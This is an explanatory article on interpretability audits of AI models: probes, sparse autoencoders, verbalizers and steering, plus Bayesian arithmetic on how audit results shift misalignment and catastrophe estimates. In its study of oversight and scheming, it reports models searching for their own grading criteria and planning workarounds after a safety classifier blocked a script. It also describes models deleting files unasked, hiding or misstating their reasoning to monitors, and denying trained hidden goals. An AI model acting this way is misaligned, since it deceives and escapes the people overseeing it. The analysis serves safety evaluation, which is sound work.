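# How interpretability audits before deployment change estimates of catastrophic AI risk

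## What is an interpretability audit, and which risk estimates does it feed?

In an interpretability audit, investigators examine an AI model's internal computations for signs of misalignment, meaning aims or reasoning that the model's developers did not intend and would reject. It is part of a broader alignment audit, which looks for misalignment by any available method, including talking with the model and reading records of its work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs such audits on its new models and cites the results when it publishes estimates of how dangerous they are.

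The main reason to examine a model's internals is the worry that a model with aims of its own might behave well during testing and badly afterwards, which researchers call scheming. Behavioural tests would then give the same result for a scheming model as for a sound one. The internal computations of the two might still differ, and an auditor who could read them would have evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide. The value of that evidence depends on what interpretability tools can detect and which probability the auditor wants to estimate.

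### From text to activations

A language model works on numbers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens, computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

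Engineers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The weights determine how the model computes the updates. They are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate vectors, called activations, are computed anew for every input. A developer can record all the activations exactly, but interpreting them is hard because nobody assigned meanings to the numbers and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. Researchers therefore work mostly with directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers. If v is a vector of length one, the dot product v·h measures how far an activation h points along v. The working hypothesis is that many concepts correspond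 to such directions, so that v·h is large when the concept is involved.

### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from two sets of texts, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a direction w and a threshold b so that w·h is above b when the activation h comes from the deceptive set and below b when it comes from the honest one. Using the difference between the two sets' average activations as the direction often works nearly as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, describes emotion vectors made in much this way from stories whose characters feel the emotion. A probe's finding is a score showing that the activation at a particular token of a transcript pointed unusually far towards "deceptive". Such a score shows that the activations carry information correlated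 with the label, but not that the model uses that information. If the two sets of texts also differed in tone or topic, the probe may be tracking that difference instead. A probe can also only find a concept that somebody thought to label.

Sparse autoencoders make it unnecessary to choose the concept beforehand. Here the researcher trains a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

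h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly every f equal to zero

Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many entries at once, which pushes each entry towards one recognisable concept. Researchers call these entries features and name each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. Its researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend), sampled transcripts from training, and flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. The team discarded groups where the feature had activated for a mundane reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction, and then read the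 most worrying of the rest. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for its own grading criteria. This is about as good as a finding gets, because it includes a named feature, a place in the transcript, and an action that a person can check.

The threshold is relative, though. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, roughly one in a hundred will cross it for any given feature even when the model is entirely sound, so the number of flags alone is weak evidence of a problem. Labels can also suggest wrongdoing where there was none. In another episode Anthropic describes, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. The absence of any activation proves even less, because the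 dictionary reproduces activations only approximately and Anthropic trained it on a single middle layer. Information in a transformer, the standard design for language models, spreads across several layers, according to WebWire's *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, a press release of August 2026.

A newer family of methods turns activations into sentences. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to summarize the content of the activation at a single token, and calls the result an activation verbalizer. Its summaries are readable but easy to over-interpret. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer, which is itself a language model, may invent details of the context. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic trusts concepts that recur across several tokens and is wary of specific details.

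Verbalizers and features sometimes support different interpretations of a model's behavior. When a safety classifier blocked part of a script, Mythos Preview planned a workaround, and features for secrecy and policy violation activated as it wrote. The verbalizer's summaries, however, described a model that treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the circumvention itself, without showing that the model thought it was wrong. Judging whether the model was scheming depends largely on that distinction.

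The remaining tool, steering, changes activations instead of only reading them. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream at every token, replacing h with h + αv (a negative α suppresses the direction), and lets the model continue. If behaviour changes, the direction has a causal effect, which the reading tools alone cannot establish. Anthropic cut real coding transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files that the user had not asked to delete, and sampled new continuations under steering. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made them rarer, apparently because the model deliberated more.

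Few people would have guessed those signs from the labels. More surprisingly, amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code strongly suppressed searching for login credentials, often because the model refused outright. So an auditor who finds an "unsafe" direction does not yet know whether amplifying it makes the model more or less dangerous. A large α also produces activations that ordinary inputs may never produce, in which case the experiment measures the behavior of an altered model.

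### Behavioural tests and written reasoning

A behavioural test uses only what the model writes or does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed models in simulated high-stakes jobs and recorded agents covertly changing code, helping users to commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened downstream. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three behavioural approaches: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. A major advantage of such tests is that evaluators can tell whether a model sabotaged code, for example, without having to interpret its internal vectors.

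The weak point of behavioural tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Awareness can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better under test than in use, but OpenAI reports one case in which models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Auditors can use steering to suppress the internal directions associated with evaluation awareness, then run the behavioural tests again. This experiment still measures behaviour, but it does so after changing the model's internals, so its results are subject to the doubts about both behavioural and internal methods.

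Many models also write out their working before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This text is part of the model's output, so reading it is a behavioural method, and its usefulness depends on how closely the text follows the computation behind it. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good can make the text a less accurate account of that computation. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a public assessment of the danger from Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error let the reward signal take account of the written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays a more alarming claim, reported by Axios, that some unreleased models hid how they reached their answers or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources are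 anonymous and the account gives no technical detail, so it is better treated as a reason to check written reasoning against activations than as a measurement of how often the two diverge.

In practice, one audit combines all of this, and interpretability can be a small part of it. In the April assessment, the main safeguard against evaluation awareness was monitored behavioural data from real work inside the company, with steering as a supporting check.

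### Before which deployment?

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text, then post-trains it to act as an assistant. The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model for coding, research and building later models. The developer may then give access to selected outsiders (a limited release) and finally to the public (a general release). Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before it opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on February 24, 2026. It published the full assessment on April 7 alongside a limited release to partners working on cyber defence, and decided against a general release.

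Six weeks of internal use therefore came before the published audit, and much of the danger arises during such use. The April assessment's risk pathways, the specified sequences of events through which a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe, include sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying the model's own weights to outside computers. All of these could happen without a public launch. Outside evaluators have started to assess internal use separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on review before internal deployment.

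Audit work can happen at any of these points. The feature alarm ran during training, behavioural tests run throughout, and monitoring continues after release. The date of a finding matters as well as its content. Anthropic did its interpretability work on early versions of Mythos Preview and cautions that they may not fully represent the final one. An audit that ends just before public release comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done inside the company.

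### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment distinguishes "coherent" misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which only some inputs bring out, perhaps very rare ones. In coherent misalignment, the assistant is broadly one consistent misaligned agent, and misaligned computations help cause most of its actions. The August report calls this "pervasive" misalignment, which is clearer. There is no sharp line between the two kinds, and Anthropic suggests a rough measure of where a model falls, based on the fraction of possible inputs that an observer with perfect interpretability would judge to elicit misaligned computation.

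Call that fraction c. If an auditor examines n inputs picked at random, the chance that at least one of them elicits misaligned computation is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

For a pervasively misaligned model with c = 0.5, ten inputs bring this probability to 99.9%. For a model with c = 0.000001, ten thousand inputs bring it to about 1%. Auditors do better than random picking because they look for suspicious situations, but nobody can say in advance how much better.

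An audit has to both elicit the computation and notice it. Interpretability has most to offer when a model is pervasively misaligned but careful. Such a model may behave well on all ten inputs, so that behavioural tests find nothing, while the telltale activations occur repeatedly. When misalignment is narrow and context-dependent, the computation never takes place on the inputs the auditor tries, so a tool that reads activations cannot find it. Anthropic similarly considers its alignment audits in general to be better evidence about coherent misalignment than about the narrow kind, for which it relies more on pilot use and monitoring.

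Anthropic also considers coherent misalignment more severe than narrow misalignment. A model that is misaligned on most inputs is more likely to be misaligned when a rare, valuable opportunity for harm arises, and it can accumulate many small actions or coordinate them over time. Training has also had more chances to penalise its open misbehaviour, so any misbehaviour that remains is more likely to be covert. Narrow misalignment that training never affected may be quite blatant to anyone who happens to find an input that triggers it.

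A "fraction of inputs" means little until someone decides how to weight the inputs, and a model that misbehaves on one input in a million could do so on exactly the inputs that matter. Anthropic concedes that even perfect interpretability might leave it unclear whether a piece of reasoning counts as misaligned. The measure also doesn't show whether misaligned behaviors are connected, so a model with a hundred unrelated bad habits could score as high as one with a single hidden plan.

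### Three probabilities

An audit gives the most direct evidence about the probability that the model is misaligned, which is one of three quantities people may mean by "the risk" after an audit. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, determines how much the audit's result should change that probability.

The probability that this model causes a catastrophe is smaller, because several further things have to go wrong. In Anthropic's method the model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed, so that

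P(successful harmful action) = P(misaligned) × P(attempt, if misaligned) × P(success, if attempted)

Evidence about alignment informs the estimate of how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action, and evidence about monitoring and security informs the estimate of how likely the attempt is to succeed. Even a successful action may only make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic gives a proportional rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the scale it worries about. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated this sort of contribution in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and judged the risk from the company's deployed models very low but not fully negligible.

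An estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI as a whole covers still more, including other developers' models, models that do not exist yet, and people who use a well-behaved model to cause catastrophic harm. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists cyberattacks and the misuse of bioweapons alongside loss of human control. By contrast, Anthropic's misalignment assessment excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

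These quantities can differ greatly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a 20% chance of attempting serious harm if it is, and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance of a successful harmful action is then 0.2%. Suppose also that such an action would raise the probability of a global catastrophe from 4% to 6%. The model's expected contribution to that probability is 0.2% of two percentage points, or 0.004 points. If an audit halves the estimated probability of misalignment, the contribution falls to 0.002 points, and the total stays at about 4%.

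The probabilities can even move in opposite directions. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but said in the same passage that it probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk, because it was more capable and staff gave it more freedom. The invented example also considers only one model. Developers build successive models by similar methods, so a discovery about one is some evidence about the others. If the models share the same flaw, an audit could change the overall probability by much more than 0.002 points.

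## How far should an audit result move the probability of misalignment?

An audit's sensitivity and false-alarm rate determine how far its result should move the probability that a model is misaligned. Sensitivity is the probability that the audit flags a misaligned model, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a model that is not misaligned. Bayes' rule combines these with the prior, the probability of misalignment before the result, to give the posterior, the probability after it.

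### A worked example

Call the prior p, the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f. Then

P(misaligned | flag) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

P(misaligned | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator of each fraction is the chance that the model is misaligned and the audit returns that result. The denominator is the total chance of that result, whether or not the model is misaligned.

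Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of misalignment is 10%, and that the audit flags 80% of misaligned models and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned, and the audit flags 80 of them and passes 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes 855. A flag therefore raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 64% (80 of 125 flagged models), and a clean audit lowers it to about 2.3% (20 of 875 passed models). For a real developer auditing one model, the 10% expresses uncertainty about that model.

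The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and the audit multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is misaligned divided by its probability if the model is sound. For a flag, the ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16. For a clean result, it is 0.20/0.95, which divides the odds by 4.75. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the logarithm of this ratio to judge how well evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, discriminates between a true claim and a false one. A finding that looks alarming can still have a ratio close to 1 if sound models produce it about as often as misaligned ones do.

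The table gives the posterior for other priors and sensitivities, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%. Each cell shows the probability after a clean audit, followed by the probability after a flag.

| Prior | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% / 9% | 0.2% / 14% | 0.05% / 16% |
| 10% | 5.5% / 53% | 2.3% / 64% | 0.6% / 68% |
| 25% | 15% / 77% | 6.6% / 84% | 1.7% / 86% |
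| 50% | 34% / 91% | 17% / 94% | 5% / 95% |

Sensitivity mostly affects how much a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment, while the false-alarm rate mostly affects how much a flag raises it. If the false-alarm rate in the main example falls from 5% to 1%, the probability after a flag rises from 64% to 90%, but the probability after a clean result barely changes (from 2.3% to 2.2%). If the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, the probability after a flag is only 31%. When misalignment is rare, most flags are false alarms even if the audit is very sensitive, as the top row shows.

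### The average posterior equals the prior

Before the audit, nobody knows which result it will return. The probability that the developer should expect to hold afterwards is the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(flag) × P(misaligned | flag) + P(clean) × P(misaligned | clean)
= P(misaligned and flag) + P(misaligned and clean)
= P(misaligned)

In the example, 12.5% × 64% + 87.5% × 2.3% comes to 8% + 2%, or the original 10%. The audit will probably lower the estimate, but the small chance of a much larger rise exactly balances the likely fall. A developer that is sure an upcoming audit will lower its estimate should already have lowered it.

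Outsiders can use this to roughly check a long run of reassuring audits. If 20 unrelated models each had a 10% chance of being misaligned and each went through the audit above, all 20 would pass only about 7% of the time. A perfect record would suggest that the prior was too high or that the audits catch much less than 80%. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and outsiders cannot tell from the record alone which is correct.

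So an audit lowers expected risk only by changing what people do. If the developer releases every model regardless of the result, 100 of the 1,000 released models are misaligned, the same as with no audit. If it holds back every flagged model, it releases 20 misaligned models and also withholds 45 sound ones. If it retrains the flagged models, and retraining actually cures half of the misaligned ones, it releases 60 misaligned models. How much either policy reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on what the misaligned models would have done after release.

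### When the tool may be blind

The example treats the 80% as known. In practice an auditor might believe that the tool catches 80% of misaligned models if it works on the relevant kind of misalignment, but see a 20% chance that it is blind to that kind and always returns a clean result. A misaligned model then passes with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

A clean result now leaves a probability of about 4%, and a flag implies 59%.

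For a single audit, the auditor would get the same answers by simply writing down a sensitivity of 64%. The blind spot makes itself felt when testing continues. Suppose the auditors add more tests of the same kind, with independent misses wherever the method works, and check alarms carefully enough that the whole series still flags only 5% of sound models. Two tests catch 96% of the misalignment that the method can detect, and two clean results leave 2.6%. Three leave 2.4%. Even a perfect series with the same blind spot leaves

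pb / [pb + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where b is the chance of blindness. With b at 20% this is about 2.3%, and no further testing of the same kind can bring it lower.

That floor equals the 2.3% in the original example only because the 20% chance of blindness happens to match the original 20% miss rate. A second independent test would have cut the figure to about 0.5% if the tool had no blind spot. Given the 20% chance of blindness, a misaligned model that passes a single audit has a 56% chance of being the kind that the tool could never have detected, so the auditors would do better to look for a different method than to run this one again.

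Safety engineers met this limit long ago. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider software that must shut down a plant on demand. If it handles 4,603 test demands without failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. An assessor who is only 99% sure of that proviso has about twice as much doubt, roughly 2% instead of 1%. In general they bound the doubt by

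a(1 − q) + q

where a is the doubt that the evidence leaves if the assumptions hold, and q is the chance that they do not. More testing shrinks a and has no effect on q. This bound is harsher than the floor above, because Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the safety claim as false whenever an assumption fails. A blind audit of an AI model merely leaves the prior where it was, so the floor is near 20% of 10% and not near 20%.

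A long run of clean results can count against the audit method. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) models an assessor who doubts that successive tests are independent. If independence is assumed, as is usual, confidence in the software approaches certainty as failure-free tests accumulate. The doubting assessor's conservative confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. A similar reversal can occur in an audit. Suppose a working probe flags 5% of transcripts even from sound models, and there is a 1% chance that a bug has disabled it. If it flags none of 100 independent transcripts, which would happen with a working probe about 0.6% of the time, the probability that it is broken rises to 63%.

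No one has a good way to measure whether a 20% chance of blindness is reasonable, but experiments give reasons to take the possibility seriously. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes for deception and found that a single universal probe raised a standard measure of discrimination by only 0.032 over their baseline. When they chose the best probe for each type of deception after the fact, the gain was 0.108. They recommend probes matched to specific threats, but these help only with threats that somebody has thought of. Using many probes also produces more false alarms, since ten independent probes that each flag 5% of sound models would together flag about 40% of them.

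*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives a clear example of a blind spot. The researchers trained a model to steer questions about renting processors towards a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. The hidden goal applied only when the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, marked the user as an enterprise customer. With an enterprise customer, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of honest ones. With a free-tier customer, it flagged 2% of the model's denials of the same goal and 2% of honest ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probe's result in the free-tier setting should not change the probability that the model has a hidden goal, despite the probe's accuracy in the enterprise setting. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona in some sense "believes" it has no hidden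 goal, and conclude that ambitious pre-deployment auditing with probes has to wait for a better understanding of such personas.

Model organisms, the deliberately misaligned models that researchers use to measure sensitivity, may not settle the matter. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a team that hoped to train known lies into models and use those models as test cases. The team came to think that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions more readily than its beliefs, so it may produce a simple reflex when the test requires strategic deception. A detector could score 95% on such reflexes and still be useless for detecting strategic deception. If so, better scores on the same test models would raise s without changing b.

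The developer is also badly placed to estimate b for its own methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that internal and external challengers try to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. It leaves open whether any practical method can reach the very high confidence that catastrophic harms would require. The floor suggests why that would be hard, since with a 10% prior and a 5% false-alarm rate, clean audits alone could bring the probability of misalignment below 0.1% only if the chance of shared blindness were below about 1%.

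### What interpretability adds to behavioural tests

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of behavioural and internal evidence as though they were unrelated would often count the same evidence twice. The correct update is

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(behaviour) × LR(internals, given behaviour)

The last factor takes only models that gave the same behavioural result and compares how often the misaligned and the sound ones produce the internal result. If the model passed the behavioural tests, the interpretability tool's usefulness depends on whether it catches misaligned models that also pass them. Its score on misaligned models in general can be a poor guide to that.

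In another invented example, behavioural tests catch 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If the prior probability of misalignment is 10%, a clean behavioural result lowers it to 4.5%. Two interpretability tools are available, and each wrongly flags 5% of the sound models that passed the behavioural tests.

| | Caught, of 100 misaligned models | Caught, of the 40 that behavioural tests miss | Probability after both results are clean |
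|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 70 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Tool B | 50 | 30 | 1.2% |

Tool B is the better purchase because Tool A, despite its higher overall score, mostly catches what behavioural tests have already found. If Tool A's misses had been independent of the behavioural misses, it would have caught 28 of the 40 cases those tests missed, leaving a probability of misalignment of about 1.5%.

If two tests each miss 20% of misaligned models and we don't know how much their errors overlap, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%. If the errors were independent, it would be 4%. These limits are Fréchet bounds, which Bloomfield and Rushby use when the parts of a safety argument may be correlated. With a 10% prior probability of misalignment and a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, two clean results could leave a probability anywhere between zero and 2.3%.

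Bloomfield and Littlewood similarly calculate how much a second argument adds to confidence. One argument with a = 10% and q = 10% supports 81% confidence. Adding a second argument of equal strength raises this to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both rest on false assumptions, and to 85.5% if that chance is 5%. If the assumptions always fail together, confidence stays at 81%. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analyse a fuller model that combines statistical testing with formal verification. In one reasonably plausible case, the second argument reduces doubt to a third of its previous level. They also found cases where an entirely supportive second argument lowers confidence.

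In AI audits, the obvious assumption that both methods share is that the auditors tried the right inputs. If misalignment appears only in certain contexts and none of those inputs triggers it, both methods will miss it, however different they seem.

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed an experiment that isolates what a model's internals can add to behavioural evidence. Two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving transcripts with the same structure. A reader would have no basis for telling the models apart, so the behavioural likelihood ratio is 1. A probe on the activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 31. If the probe did not flag a denial, the odds that the model is lying would fall by a factor of about 16. These ratios apply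 to the two models tested, and the free-tier result shows how abruptly they can collapse.

The researchers also obtained this information from the models' outputs. They asked the models whether they had answered truthfully, and compared the probability each assigned to an admission with the probability it assigned to a denial. This method uses no activations, so it is closer to a behavioural test than to interpretability. Across eight model organisms, its median score for distinguishing lies from honest denials was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe and 50% for chance. An auditor who had already taken the output probabilities into account might therefore learn much less from the probe. But the two methods could score similarly and still make different mistakes, so the auditor would need to know how much their mistakes overlap.

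*AuditBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring the added value directly. In its experiments, an AI investigator tries to identify a hidden behaviour that researchers have trained into a model, using either chat access alone or chat access plus one extra tool. On one group of models, access to internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On another group, the rate stayed at around 34%, and the best behavioural tools beat the interpretability tools. Naming a hidden behaviour is harder than flagging a model, so these rates cannot be used directly in the formula. Still, they suggest that the conditional likelihood ratio can be modest in practice, at least when the behavioural tests are good. *How often do audits catch models trained to be misaligned?* covers the detection rates.

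### Where the prior comes from

The prior probability of misalignment can't be based on an observed frequency, because nobody has a collection of advanced models whose true aims are known. Published estimates are personal judgements about future systems, and most concern scheming, which is narrower than misalignment in general.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates a probability of about 25% that a model will scheme, meaning that it will perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later. The estimate applies to a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than human level. He assumes that developers pretrain the model on text and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks, as is standard, and that they have no strong interpretability tools for detecting or preventing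 scheming.

Carlsmith's main argument for worry is that if good performance in training helps a model gain power, a very wide range of goals would motivate it to perform well, while the goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. But scheming may not advance the model's goals, and the extra reasoning it takes may reduce the performance that training rewards. He stresses that he is "just pulling a number from my gut" and has no quantitative model behind his estimate.

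In *How will we update about scheming?* (January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt also gives a probability of about 25% for the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete. He says his estimate depends strongly on how developers design and train future models. He considers properties such as a model's capacity for goal-directed reasoning that people cannot read, and where its capabilities come from. He treats direct observations, such as catching models in problematic behaviour, as a separate kind of evidence.

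He also estimates that if scheming turns out to be a big problem, there is a 55% chance that "smoking guns" will turn up before very powerful AI arrives, and a 45% chance that none will. These figures roughly limit how much a lack of smoking guns should reassure us. Suppose that his 25% is also the chance that scheming is a big problem, which he does not quite say, and that a smoking gun never appears unless it is. Finding none, perhaps for years, would then lower the probability from 25% to about 13%.

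A later post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, puts the probability of scheming at about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from the roughly 25% its author might have guessed in 2022. The main evidence is behavioural. Models such as DeepSeek R1 can reason at length before answering, and their written reasoning in ordinary training environments shows no trace of scheming. The author argues that pretraining on human text makes a model's intermediate reasoning mostly benign, and that current rewards push it only weakly towards scheming. A commenter objected that one OpenAI model reasoned explicitly and at great length about what would earn reward. The author replied that those examples came from environments that pointed the model towards such behaviour.

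Moving from 25% to 15% divides the odds by about 1.9, while the clean audit in the running example divides them by 4.75. So anyone who accepts the example's error rates is claiming to learn considerably more from one audit than this author learned from a whole generation of reasoning models. That is a strong claim, though it could be true of a very good audit.

An auditor who borrows one of these priors should check which evidence it already includes. Carlsmith assumes that strong interpretability is unavailable, so an audit result can count as new information. The 15% estimate already accounts for countermeasures people might use. If good audits are among them, updating on a clean audit counts part of the same evidence twice. The priors also describe systems more capable than many that developers audit today, and Carlsmith expects the risk to grow with capability.

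*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives a more basic reason to doubt all such numbers. It argues that many current research practices are too loose to support strong claims that today's systems can or cannot scheme, and it compares research on AI scheming to earlier attempts to teach apes language, which caused great excitement and ultimately failed. If that is right, the agreement between two estimates of 25% is weak evidence for 25%, particularly if the people who made them have read the same arguments.

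One response is to use a set of priors instead of a single one. In conservative Bayesian inference, which *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) develops for software, the assessor states only the beliefs that can be justified, updates every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst posterior. Suppose an auditor can justify only that the prior lies between 10% and 25%, and keeps the 20% chance of blindness. After a clean audit, the probability of misalignment lies between 4% and 11%, and a developer arguing for release would have to report 11%. After a flag, it lies between 59% and 81%. Someone arguing to cancel the model because of that flag should use 59%, since the cautious prior depends on the claim being made.

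## When does finding misalignment lower the chance of catastrophe?

An audit lowers the chance of catastrophe only if it flags the misaligned model, the developer acts on the flag, and that action prevents the harm. If any of these steps fails, the model can cause the same harm as if nobody had audited it.

### From a flag to a prevented harm

The running example has a 10% prior probability that a model is misaligned and an audit that flags 80% of misaligned models and 5% of sound ones. Suppose also that a misaligned model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe once deployed, and that a sound model has none. All these figures are invented. Without an audit, the risk of catastrophe is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%.

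Call the 5% h, and let e be the probability that the developer acts effectively on a true flag. With p for the prior and s for the sensitivity, as before,

risk = p × h × (1 − s × e)

The audit misses 20 misaligned models in every 1,000 models audited. If the developer acts effectively on every true flag, the risk falls to 0.1%, all from those 20 models. If it acts effectively on only half of the true flags, another 40 misaligned models stay in use and the risk is 0.3%.

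The value of e can fall to one half even when each step usually works. Suppose a true flag reaches the people who can stop the project 90% of the time, they decide to act on 80% of the flags that reach them, and the remedy works 70% of the time. Then e is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5.

Starting from 0.3%, raising the audit's sensitivity to 95% would lower the risk to about 0.26%, while raising e, the share of true flags the developer handles properly, to 80% would lower it to 0.18%. A developer that mishandles half of its true flags would therefore gain more from improving its response than from improving the audit's sensitivity. False alarms may also weaken the response. In the example, they make up 45 of every 125 flags, and staff who have spent weeks chasing them may be slower to stop work for the next flag.

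### False reassurance

So far the example assumes that people treat a model that passes the audit just as they would have treated it without one. But a clean result is a reason to trust the model, and people supervise a trusted model less. They may give it longer tasks and wider permissions, and read less of what it does. If looser oversight multiplies the chance of harm from a misaligned model that passes by k, then

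risk = p × h × [(1 − s) × k + s × (1 − e)]

Suppose k is 3 and the developer acts on half of the true flags. The 20 misaligned models that pass the audit now each have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which contributes 0.3% to the overall risk. The 40 that the audit flagged but the developer left in use contribute another 0.2%. The total is 0.5%, the same as without the audit.

In general, the audit stops reducing risk when k reaches 1 + se/(1 − s). If the developer acts on every true flag, this break-even value rises from 3 to 5. If the audit catches only 50% of misaligned models and the developer acts on half of the true flags, it is 1.5. Weaker audits become a net harm at a lower k because they pass more misaligned models, which then get extra freedom.

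Nobody has measured k, but the extra freedom that Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview is an example of the mechanism. Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. The staff's trust came from testing and daily use in general, and nothing suggests that interpretability results played a special role.

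A developer can also keep or tighten its safeguards after a model passes an audit. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to be better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still extended its monitoring for misalignment to all external uses in which the model operates tools, although this required significant computing power, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If developers do this whenever a model passes, k could stay near 1 or fall below it.

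### Retraining until a model passes

A developer whose model fails an audit will often train another and audit that one too. If the developer repeats this until a model passes, the released model will always have a clean result. How strongly that result indicates safety depends on why the earlier models failed.

Suppose first that each attempt is an independent draw, with a new 10% chance of misalignment. The developer discards each flagged model and releases the first one that passes. This model has a 2.3% chance of being misaligned, however many attempts came before it, and the risk of catastrophe is 2.3% × 5%, or about 0.11%. (This is slightly above 0.1% because the developer always ends up releasing something.)

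Now suppose all the attempts share one possible cause of misalignment, such as a flaw in the training data. There is a 10% chance that the flaw exists and makes every attempt misaligned, and a 90% chance that every attempt is sound. If the flaw exists, each attempt still has a 20% chance of passing the audit, so it takes five attempts on average for a model to pass. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes will therefore release a misaligned model whenever the flaw exists, and the risk returns to 0.5%.

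The table shows the probability that the released model is misaligned, given the number of failures before it.

| Failures before the pass | Independent attempts | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 86% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 99% |

A developer that reports only the final, clean audit leaves out the number that matters most if there is a shared cause.

Repeated failures can also make the developer stop. If it abandons the project after two failures in a row, the risk under a shared cause is 0.18%, and it abandons only 1 in 400 sound projects. The risk is 0.24% if it allows three failures and 0.34% if it allows five.

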